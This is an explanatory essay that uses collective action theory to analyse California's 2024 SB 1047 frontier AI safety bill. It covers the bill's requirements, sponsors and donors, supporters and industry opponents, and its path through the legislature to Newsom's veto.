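# California's SB 1047 fight as a contest of concentrated and diffuse interests

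## Concentrated and diffuse interests, and how a bill becomes law in California

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. It was popular in most polls. The Assembly, the lower house, passed the final version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

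SB 1047 was popular and cleared both houses comfortably, but it still failed. One common explanation is based on how much each person had at stake. Political scientists call an interest diffuse when very many people share it but each has too little at stake to make acting alone worthwhile, and concentrated when a few people or firms each have enough at stake to make acting worthwhile. On this account, the bill failed because a handful of companies and investors stood to lose a lot, while nearly every Californian stood to gain only a little from safer AI.

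### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in large groups usually have no reason to band together to pursue a common interest. Earlier scholars had mostly assumed that they would. A law that protects a group protects every member, including those who did nothing to get it passed. So each member compares v, what the law is worth to that member, with C, the cost of a campaign for it. A member acts alone only if v is greater than C, however much the group as a whole would gain.

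Suppose 40 million residents each value a safety rule at $50, or $2 billion in total. The rule would cost one firm $20 million, and a $1 million campaign would decide whether it passes. The firm would come out $19 million ahead by paying for a campaign against it. A resident who paid for a campaign in favor would spend $1 million to gain $50. The rule therefore fails, even though it is worth 100 times as much to residents as it would cost the firm.

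Pooling the money would solve this in principle, since the residents' campaign would cost them two and a half cents each. But a resident who doesn't pay still gets the rule if everyone else pays, and one resident's two and a half cents won't buy it if nobody else does. This is a collective action problem, in which the group would gain if its members acted, but each does better to leave the work to the others. Just over 20,000 residents could fund the whole campaign and still come out ahead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a subgroup has its own collective action problem, and its members may also resent the millions who pay nothing.

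Real campaigns only shift the odds, but the firm still has much more reason to spend than a resident does. If every dollar buys the same small increase in the chance of winning, up to certainty at $1 million, a dollar from the firm returns $20 in expected savings, while a dollar from a resident returns 0.005 cents.

Some groups do organise, and Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives two conditions that make this possible. The group may be small enough for its members to notice what the others contribute and bargain over it, as two large firms in one industry can. Or it may have "selective incentives", rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed, such as a union's closed shop or the journals a medical association sends its members. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly meet neither condition.

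When stakes are unequal, the member with the most to gain may find it worth paying for everything alone, while the rest ride free. Among AI companies, the largest developers would then pay for lobbying that also helps the small ones. The public could benefit in the same way. A single rich donor to whom avoiding catastrophe was worth more than $1 million would fund the residents' campaign alone, which would give a diffuse interest a lobby.

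In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray dispute that size is always a handicap. They model groups competing for a prize and find that the effect of size depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises for each contributor. If it rises at least as fast as the square of the effort, larger groups do better whatever the prize. If it rises more slowly, they still do better when the prize is public enough, meaning that one member's enjoyment of it takes little from another's. Many people each making a small, easy effort can together outdo one person making a strenuous one. With the invented figures, in a contest where cost rises with the square of effort and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, the residents together exert ten times the firm's effort.

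Protection from catastrophe is an almost purely public prize, so on this model Californians should have had the advantage. But the way lobbying works moves the result back towards Olson's. A firm can hire its tenth lobbyist for roughly the price of the first, while a resident has to spend an evening learning what the bill does before doing anything useful, and for many people that evening is worth more than $50. Olson's argument is therefore stronger for money and professional lobbying than for phone calls and votes, which take a supporter little effort once they know about the bill.

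### Four types of politics, and the policy entrepreneur

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which DeLong reviewed in *Models of Regulation* (1982), the Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs are concentrated or diffuse. When benefits are concentrated and costs are diffuse, as with subsidies for sugar growers, he expected client politics, in which the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists. When both are concentrated, as with workplace safety rules, he expected interest-group politics, in which organised groups such as unions and employers fight each other. When both are diffuse, he expected majoritarian politics, in which no group is much involved. When benefits are diffuse but costs are concentrated, he expected the losers to organise and the beneficiaries not to. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such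 a policy needs somebody to take up the cause of an unorganised public.

That somebody is a policy entrepreneur, who may be a legislator who wants a reputation or believes in the cause, or an outside group with a donor behind it. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and an outside group that proposes the bill and campaigns for it is called a sponsor. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a Princeton textbook on political analysis, gives the example of Henry Waxman, a congressman who helped people with rare diseases to organise, after which Congress passed subsidies for the drugs they needed. The chapter advises policy entrepreneurs to organise the supporters and so turn the fight into interest-group politics. Otherwise, according to the chapter, proponents usually lose or have to settle for something more modest.

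SB 1047 looks like a textbook case of entrepreneurial politics, with a few developers bearing the cost and everyone else sharing the benefit, but there are two reasons to be cautious about that label. The Princeton chapter replaces Wilson's distinction with a focus on which side has organised, on the ground that politics itself decides where costs and benefits fall. A bill's author can redraft it to spare one firm or burden another. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, objects that often nobody knows in advance how costs and benefits will fall. Opponents of SB 1047 said that it would hurt small developers who build on models that others release, as well as the largest companies. If they were right, the costs were much less concentrated than they first appear.

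### Why protection from AI catastrophe is an extreme case

Clean air also benefits millions of people who never lobby for it, but someone with asthma at least knows that dirty air is doing harm now. The Princeton chapter gives "future victims of gun violence" as an example of a group that cannot organise, because its members don't yet know who they are. The victims of an AI catastrophe are in the same position, and organising on their behalf is harder still because there may never be any victims.

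Uncertainty also shrinks the stake. If a resident values staying alive at $10 million and thinks a rule lowers their chance of dying by one in 200,000, the rule is worth $50 to them, which is one way to arrive at the invented figure above. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would pay nothing, while a researcher who puts the risk at several per cent would pay a great deal. This is one reason to expect a small, intense group of supporters within a large, indifferent one.

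Much of the benefit also goes to people who have no say. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes possible harm to California's 40 million residents and to people around the world. Someone in Ohio or Lagos can't vote for governor of California, and neither can someone who will be born in 2060, so a politician who counted only votes would ignore them.

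Unorganised voters still have some influence over politicians. According to the Princeton chapter, a politician may serve them for fear that they will later become angry and trace the harm back to a particular decision. That fear is weaker when the harm is years away, since by then the politician may hold another office or none. The chapter treats asteroid defence as a similar good, because it insures against a remote disaster and no strong lobby demands it. But hardly anyone opposes asteroid defence, while rules for AI developers have well-funded opponents. The safety groups, organisations that campaign for rules against catastrophic harm from AI, had to bargain with those opponents.

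### What each side gets if talks fail

Bargaining power, the ability to move an outcome towards what one wants, depends largely on how well each side does if they reach no deal. This favours a bill's opponents from the start, because the law stays as it was if the bill fails. For SB 1047, as Kohler and Klaus explain, the existing law was the common law of torts, under which developers must already take reasonable care not to harm others and may be sued after harm occurs. The opponents could accept that, but the bill's backers wanted the state to be able to act before anyone was harmed.

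Opponents have a reason to bargain only if they fear that the bill will pass without their consent. Let q be the chance that the original bill becomes law if talks fail. Without a deal, the invented firm expects to lose q times $20 million, so it should accept any amended bill that costs it less than that. The limit is $10 million if q is one half, but only $2 million if q is one tenth. If a deal would make passage certain, the backers should accept any version worth more than half of the original to them when q is one half, and almost any version when q is one tenth.

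A favourable poll, a famous ally or a friendly committee chair raises q, which helps the backers get a stronger bill. A hint that the governor has doubts lowers q, which helps the opponents even if the governor never vetoes the bill.

### The path of a California bill

How large q can be depends on how many people can stop the bill. A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can do so, and California has many. A guide by the California Budget & Policy Center, a research organisation, describes them.

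The leaders of each house assign a new bill to one or more policy committees, which consider its merits and often amend it. SB 1047 began in the Senate. In the Assembly, the privacy and consumer protection committee passed it 8 to 0 on 18 June, and the judiciary committee passed it 9 to 1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

The bill then goes to the appropriations committee, which estimates what it would cost the state. If the estimate reaches a threshold of $150,000 in the Assembly, or between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, the committee generally places the bill on the "suspense file" to be decided later. Twice a year, the committee announces its decisions on hundreds of these bills in one rapid hearing. The bills it holds cannot advance that year, and the chair typically gives no reason.

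Sabalow reports in *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process* (2025) that the two committees killed about a third of the 830 bills on their files in August 2024. Of the 2,403 bills that died in the two-year session, only 25 failed because a majority voted no. A lobbyist told Sabalow that the chair has the most influence over which bills survive, and the news site LAist reports that the Senate committee often kills bills at the urging of the governor's administration. A governor can thus stop a bill months before it would reach his desk. SB 1047 went on the Senate's suspense file on 6 May 2024 and came off it ten days later.

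Most bills then need 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly or 21 in the 40-member Senate. Because the requirement is a fixed number of votes, not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no, and is less noticeable. After the first house passes a bill, the second repeats the whole sequence. If the second house amends it, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May, but nine senators voted against it at concurrence in August.

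The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature, and has about a month to decide on bills that arrive at the end of the session. Of the 1,206 bills that the news organisation CalMatters (2024) counted in 2024, Newsom vetoed 189, or 15.7 per cent. The rate in 2025 was 13.4 per cent, compared with a ten-year average of 15 per cent, according to Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025). So, with no other information about a bill, its chance of a veto is roughly one in seven.

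The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, but in practice it doesn't. *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024) dates the last override of a vetoed bill to July 1979 and the last override of a single budget item to February 1980. *The governor's all-powerful veto* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reported 8,710 vetoes over the following four decades without one override. Lack of votes is seldom the reason, since 170 of the 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate, with 30, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

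The reluctance to override is itself a small collective action problem. The legislature as a whole would gain standing from an override, but the members who voted for it would face the governor's displeasure. Dan Schnur, a politics professor, told CalMatters that an unhappy governor tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members responsible. Thad Kousser, another political scientist, suggested that many legislators are content to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not vote against. Legislators usually respond to a veto by trying again. In 2026, after public feeling against data centres had grown, they sent Newsom a bill on the centres' water use that was nearly identical to one he had vetoed a year earlier (La, *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk*, 2026).

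### What the theory predicts at each stage

If Olson is right, a bill like SB 1047 will exist because of a few people with unusual reasons to care, such as donors, researchers and an ambitious legislator, and hardly at all because of the residents it would protect. His argument also implies that the firms with the most to lose will organise against it first, and that smaller firms will leave most of the expense to them.

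SB 1047's backers faced poor odds in committee, where few voters are watching and a chair can use the suspense file to kill a bill without a recorded vote. If concentrated interests are as strong as the simplest version of the theory implies, the bill should have died there. It passed the appropriations committees of both houses, so either its backers were better organised than a diffuse interest usually is or its opponents were slow to start.

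If the theory is right, amendments should reduce costs for identifiable firms, and reduce them further as a veto becomes more likely. If the backers had kept the provisions those firms most disliked, that would count against the theory.

Floor votes are public, so a bill's popularity should help it most there. But legislators who expect the governor to make the final decision risk little by voting yes, so a lopsided vote is weak evidence of political strength.

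The theory gives the concentrated side its greatest advantage when a bill reaches the governor. Opponents then have to persuade only one person, whom voters will judge on dozens of other matters. A single veto is weak evidence for the theory, since one bill in seven is vetoed. Later evidence can test whether the pressure on Newsom came mainly from those with money at stake, and whether his objections matched theirs. After a veto, the theory predicts that the legislature will not override it, whatever the polls found. It then predicts a second bill that the largest firms can accept, unless some event in the meantime has made voters angry enough for politicians to fear them.

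## What SB 1047 required and who backed it

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, on 7 February 2024. Legislators rewrote it several times before the final votes. The first version is the best guide to what its backers wanted, because most of the public bargaining came later.

### Which models the bill covered

The duties fell on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the single arithmetic steps that make up a training run) to train it, or if it would probably perform about as well as a model trained on that scale. In the press release that accompanied the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener estimated that such a training run would cost over $100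 million. No public model had reached the threshold. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much computing power, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing.

The first version of the bill, however, set no minimum training cost. Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, so a model as good as the best of 2024 might cost far less to train a few years later and still be covered. By June, legislators had fixed this by adding a minimum of $100 million.

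SB 1047 would have required developers to look for any "hazardous capability", an ability that would make certain disasters, which the bill called critical harms, much easier to bring about. These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage from a model committing crimes on its own, and other threats of comparable severity. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group that supported the bill, wanted Wiener to drop the $500 million figure, but it stayed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the institute argued that testers would find it extremely hard to judge in advance whether an attack would do that much damage.

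### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. If it could, it would certify this to the state under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the other duties. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless.

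The Senate committee expected most developers to fall short of this, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists. Those developers could still train the model if they took precautions. They had to secure it against theft, including by highly skilled and well-funded thieves, and be able to shut it down promptly. They also had to follow guidance from the federal standards agency and industry best practices, and write and follow a safety and security protocol.

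The bill centred on the protocol, in which the developer would list the tests it planned to run, the results that would rule out a hazardous capability, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The tests had to account for the possibility that outside experts would retrain the model to bring out dangerous abilities, and they had to be described in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The developer would send the state a copy of the protocol, put senior staff in charge of carrying it out, and review it every year.

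If the finished model still failed the test, the developer could release it with safeguards against misuse. The bill forbade training or release only where an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Developers did not need the state's permission at any stage. They judged their own risk, a senior officer certified compliance once a year, and the attorney general could sue if that judgement looked wrong. The Future of Life Institute asked for independent audits because it thought large companies should not be "grading their own homework". Trade associations thought the bill was impossible to obey, because a developer cannot test a model it has not trained. The Senate committee replied that they had misread the bill, which only required developers to determine whether they could rule out the danger, and let them proceed with safeguards if they could not.

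The shutdown requirement was less clear. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model and every copy and derivative of it on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This is simple for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but the bill left open whether the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had to be able to stop copies on other people's machines. Later amendments limited the duty to copies the developer controls, but by then critics were routinely complaining about a "kill switch".

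Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. An incident could be the theft or escape of a model's parameters, a serious failure of its controls, unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, or sustained unsafe behaviour that no user had asked for.

### Cloud companies, a new agency and a public computer

The bill also imposed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days; at 40 per cent of capacity, it would need about a month. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the computers for, much as banks do with new accounts. The operator also had to keep the records for seven years and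 be able to cut the customer off in an emergency. Wiener said this would help keep such models away from criminals and hostile governments.

The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology to review developers' certificates, publish summaries, issue guidance and advise the attorney general on possible violations. The division would have charged developers fees to cover its costs.

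The bill gave employees the right to tell the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that their company was breaking the safety rules, and barred the company from stopping them or retaliating. It also required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate unlawfully between customers. Finally, if a later state budget paid for it, the bill would create CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for research on safe AI and for groups that could not afford to rent one.

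### What a violation would have cost

The attorney general could ask a court for a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for any later violation. For a model with $100 million in such costs, the limits were $10 million and $30 million.

The penalty depended on the cost of the model rather than the harm it did. For the $100 million model, a first fine could not exceed $10 million, which was 2 per cent of the minimum damage that counted as a critical harm. Complying would not always have been more profitable than risking the fine. Suppose a developer could save $3 million by skipping some tests and put the chance of a maximum fine at one in four. The expected fine would be $2.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip the tests.

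The court's other powers threatened companies much more than the fines did. It could award damages to people who were harmed, order a full shutdown, or, where there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, order the company to delete the model. Deleting a $100 million model would cost its owner at least ten times the largest fine for a first violation. The court could also disregard subsidiaries that a company had set up to avoid liability. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the real reason for the industry's resistance was that "liability is alien to tech".

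### Who would have paid, and who would have gained

Wiener told the Senate committee that the safety duties would fall on "a very small handful" of developers. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release and protect them from theft. The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous". A company that kept its promise was already doing much of what SB 1047 required, so the bill would mainly have taken away its freedom to stop. Wiener said in hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would be under to make a profit.

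The bill's main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would have been spread thinly across everybody, but several smaller benefits would have gone to specific groups that could see what they stood to gain. Employees with concerns about their company would have got legal protection. Start-ups would have got published prices from the cloud companies they depend on. Academics, who badly wanted computing power, would have got CalCompute. The Senate committee cited a report that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 of the specialised chips used in AI, while Meta was aiming for 350,000. In Wilson's terms, the bill combined a diffuse benefit with a few concentrated ones, which gave some organised groups their own reason to support it.

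### How the bill found a legislator

In September 2023, five months before SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294, an intent bill. Such a bill states what the legislature means to do later, and it cannot move through committees at that point in the year. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, he explained that he wanted reactions from researchers, companies and labour leaders before he wrote the real text. This was an easy and useful step for an unorganised interest, because anyone who worried about AI now knew which legislator to call.

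Wiener represents San Francisco, home to many of the people who worry most about AI and many of those who build it. The supporters' side of the story comes mostly from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander sympathised with the bill and relied on anonymous sources in the campaign. He quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons", where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. He adds that a former girlfriend of his once explained AI risk to a state senator, after working out her pitch in the car on the way. Olson's theory does not account well for this kind of influence. Reaching a legislator can take very little effort for someone who moves in the same circles, even if it takes a lot for the average resident.

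SB 294 described a somewhat stricter law than SB 1047. A state body would have assessed developers' safety plans and carried out audits as needed, and companies that failed to take precautions would have faced "strong liability". Under SB 1047, the new division would mostly have read certificates, and only the attorney general could have sued under the act. Wiener later told start-up founders that his office had begun listening to the tech community the previous autumn. Industry may therefore have prompted some of the softening before SB 1047 existed, although SB 294 was too vague to be sure how much was lost.

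Wiener had also consulted safety researchers. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, said that clear policies for spotting early warning signs could remove most of the risk with little harm to innovation. Researchers like him could give a legislator a workable list of requirements that would be hard to get elsewhere.

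### The three sponsors

Three outside groups sponsored SB 1047, and their reasons were quite different.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation founded by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Its main contribution was probably technical knowledge. In 2023 the Center had also organised a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. When the trade group Chamber of Progress told senators that the dangers were imaginary, the Senate committee quoted the statement in reply.

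Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, had grown in four years to about a thousand young people around the world, according to Astral Codex Ten. It spoke for those who will live longest with the consequences of AI, which is about as close as politics can get to representing future victims. It also brought energy and, later, contacts in Hollywood.

Economic Security California Action belongs to a national progressive group that wants to spread economic power more widely. Its announcement of the bill, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), put CalCompute in the headline and presented safety testing as an additional benefit. It told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller firms need, which is why the bill had rules on pricing. Alexander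 believes that the California group thought of CalCompute and that someone made a deal to merge two wish lists. The merger is plausible, but CalCompute predates the group's sponsorship. It was already in SB 294, and Wiener traced it to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

This was an ordinary political trade. The safety groups gained a partner that was hard to dismiss as caring only about speculative risks, and the progressives gained a bill that could create a public computer. The drawback was that the pricing rules and customer checks gave the cloud companies their own reasons to dislike the bill.

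### Who paid the sponsors

Olson's argument allows for a rich donor who values a public good enough to pay for it alone. The safety groups had two such sources of money. One was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) and a second notice (Open Philanthropy, 2023) describe its grants. The other was Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gives through a process described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The fund also lists his later grants.

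| Donor | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Center for AI Safety | 2024 | $1,146,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | $1,621,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Encode Justice | 2024 | $50,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | $772,000 |
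| Jaan Tallinn | Encode (formerly Encode Justice) | 2025 | $516,000 |

All of this was general support, so the amounts don't measure what anyone spent on SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety also did much research unrelated to California politics. The dates still give some indication of which money could have helped with the bill. Open Philanthropy intended its October 2023 "exit grant" to cover about a year of running costs, and that year included almost the whole fight. Of the Action Fund's $1.62 million from Tallinn in 2024, $1.12 million went out as early "speculation grants" before the main decisions of that round and may have arrived in time to help, while the rest probably came too late.

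Tallinn funded groups well beyond the bill's sponsors. The Senate committee listed 41 supporters in April 2024, including the sponsors, and at least seven of them received grants totalling about $3.1 million in his 2024 round. They included FAR AI, a safety research group, and a training programme for young safety researchers. These groups existed to work on AI risk and were unlikely to oppose the bill, so the grants don't show that he bought their support. But without a few donors, there would have been far fewer organisations to list.

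Encode Justice's 2024 grant was about one thirty-second the size of the Action Fund's. A year later its grant was ten times larger. Losing a prominent fight doesn't seem to have hurt it with donors, which is one reason a policy entrepreneur may take on a bill with poor odds.

### The charge against Hendrycks

Critics of the bill accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a start-up that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models, and they argued that he was lobbying for a law that would bring it customers. The charge was easy to believe because, from June, the bill included mandatory outside audits starting in 2028, and a company that sold testing tools could expect to benefit if every large developer had to prove that its models were safe.

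Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares, which Alexander, an admirer, values at about $20 million. The value of shares in a young private company is mostly guesswork, but even if these were worth a fraction of that, giving them up was strong evidence that he hadn't backed the bill to enrich the company. He remained a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so he still had a tie to the industry.

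Alexander was not a neutral source on the funding either, because he was one of six people who advised Tallinn in the track that supplied $1.5 million of the Action Fund's 2024 grant.

### Scientists and employees

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill from the day Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio called the bill a major step towards the requirements he had been recommending to legislators, and Wiener later publicised a Fortune article in which Bengio defended it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, also spoke for the bill. Lessig was a useful ally because opponents were calling the bill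 an attack on open software, and he had spent much of his career defending the free sharing of software and culture.

None of the four had an obvious financial reason to want the bill. Their reputations were at stake, though, and a professor who has warned the public about a danger may enjoy seeing a legislature agree. That is a weaker motive than financial interest, and it also applied to the other eminent researchers who opposed the bill just as publicly.

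On 9 September, with the bill on the governor's desk, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it. By the end of the month, the sponsors counted more than 120. Many of the signers had worked for companies that opposed the bill. Those who still held shares were asking for a law that their employers said would damage the business.

They also stood to gain from the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told CalMatters that he supported the bill partly because it protected whistleblowers. Until recently, OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and losing stock options that could be worth millions. In June, he and more than a dozen others had published a letter asking for stronger whistleblower protection. The Assembly committee quoted the letter at the start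 of its analysis of SB 1047, then recommended broader protection in the bill. No other group of supporters can point to such a direct effect on the bill's text.

Kokotajlo believed SB 1047 would have prevented or quickly exposed a 2022 incident in which Microsoft gave a few thousand people in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval OpenAI's own rules required. This is doubtful, because models of that period used far less computing power than 10^26 FLOP, so the bill's duties would probably not have applied. His stronger, more general point was that outsiders should not rely on a company to follow its own procedures when it is in a hurry and a lot of money is involved.

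### Musk, the unions and Hollywood

Elon Musk's support surprised people who saw the bill as a Democratic attack on business. His own company, xAI, would have had to comply with it. The duties would have been much the same for xAI as for its competitors OpenAI and Google, and a young company with no safety procedures in place might have found them harder to meet. That weakens the cynical explanation that he accepted the bill because it burdened his competitors too. He had also worried about AI for years, and Alexander gives Hendrycks much of the credit for persuading him to speak up.

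The coalition behind the bill changed considerably over the year. In April, the 38 supporters other than the sponsors were mostly safety groups, student societies, small AI companies and investors. The only union among them was a council of iron workers. By June, the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation had joined. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action), lists as supporters the food workers' union, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the National Organization for Women, a parents' group, more than 70 academics and more than 180 artists, most of them from Hollywood.

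SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcasters, was the best known of the new arrivals. Its members had a large private stake in AI because it can copy their faces and voices, but SB 1047 did not address such copying. Alexander thought the union's letter to the governor read as though the union would support almost any law against AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, wrote more sharply that Encode Justice had recruited over a hundred actors who knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them did not believe in it. But a later open letter from artists dealt with the danger of catastrophe more directly, and Alexander counts a few people in show business as consistent allies. One is the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a long-time follower of effective altruism, a charitable movement that worried about AI well before most people did.

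Ball meant this as a criticism, but members of a coalition do not need to share the same reasons. The women's and parents' groups had no more at stake in frontier models than other residents did. They broadened the coalition, and a legislator can ignore a hundred AI researchers more easily than a list that includes the SEIU and the National Organization for Women.

### What the supporters could offer or threaten

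The supporters were strongest in expertise and reputation. They could help write a bill, explain it to committee staff and assure nervous legislators that serious people believed in the danger. This mattered a lot in committee, where few legislators knew the subject. A former assistant secretary of defence and the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre also praised the bill, which made it harder to dismiss as the worry of a few activists.

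These supporters had much less power to reward or punish a governor. Hinton and Bengio live in Canada and cannot vote in California. Tallinn is Estonian, and American law bars foreign nationals who live abroad from donating to candidates for any office, so he could fund advocates but not a campaign. Musk had money and an enormous audience, but he had endorsed Donald Trump in July, so a Democratic governor could expect little from him. Employees could put pressure on their companies by embarrassing them or resigning, but this gave them no leverage over the governor.

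The unions had members who vote, volunteers and campaign money, all of which politicians want. But a large union has many requests in front of the governor every September and has to choose which to fight for. For most of these unions, a bill about catastrophic risk would have come well below wages, jobs and the use of AI at work. Their support for the bill therefore carried less weight than it would have in a fight over their own contracts.

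Among ordinary voters, the sponsors reported that more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to support the bill and more than 7,000 signed a petition. A phone call takes a few minutes, and Esteban and Ray's model gives a large group the advantage when acting takes so little effort. But even if every caller lived in California, they made up only about one in 10,000 residents.

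Some supporters warned only after the veto that SB 1047 was the mildest deal the industry would ever get, and that they would write the next one with unions and critics of Big Tech. Such a threat works only if the other side hears it before the decision and believes it. In September 2024 the alliance was only a few months old, and neither the companies nor the governor had seen it win anything.

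## Who opposed the bill and what they spent

In April 2024, SB 1047 had 41 organisations in favour and nine against, according to a Senate committee's list reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). By the end of August, more than 150 companies, groups and individuals had come out against the bill. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a later Senate analysis, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

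That ratio counts only the names each side put on the record, so a two-person start-up counts as much as a federation of unions. It implies about 50 registered supporters, although hundreds of academics, artists and AI company employees eventually signed letters supporting the bill. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had activated a network of AI companies. An investor with stakes in dozens of start-ups can recruit dozens of opponents with a few emails, whereas the bill's backers had to win over each union or women's group separately.

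### The trade associations moved first

According to Olson, the hardest part of collective action is getting a group organised. The technology companies had done that long before SB 1047, through trade associations with their own staff and dues. On 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee for itself and seven other associations, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) (CalChamber, 2024). The Chamber of Progress, another technology group, wrote separately. These nine groups were the only opponents on the April list, and no AI developer was listed under its own name.

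CalChamber mainly complained that the bill held the wrong people responsible. If someone retrains a model to help build a weapon, it argued, the law should punish that person rather than a developer who could not foresee or block every use. It also thought size was a poor guide to danger, because a small model built to do harm would escape the bill while a large, harmless one bore the full cost of complying. That is true, but the obvious remedy, covering small models too, would have burdened the small developers that the opponents said they were worried about.

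The associations also wanted California to wait for the federal government, whose standards agency was writing guidance on testing under an executive order from President Biden. In July, the Republican Party promised to repeal that order, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

O'Boyle (2024), arguing the Chamber of Progress's case, praised CalCompute but thought the rest of the bill outweighed it. According to the Senate analysis on CalMatters, the association also argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers by favouring their models, and models built on them, over those of newcomers. Yet the association's members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Los Angeles Times). If the argument was right, some of the association's largest members were paying to oppose a bill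 that would have helped them.

By late August, the associations had stopped asking for changes. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which went to the Assembly on 23 August, conceded that recent amendments had touched on two of its concerns, the perjury penalty and the timing of duties around training, but insisted that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could save the bill. A bill's author gains little by offering more to opponents who take that position, except perhaps with the governor.

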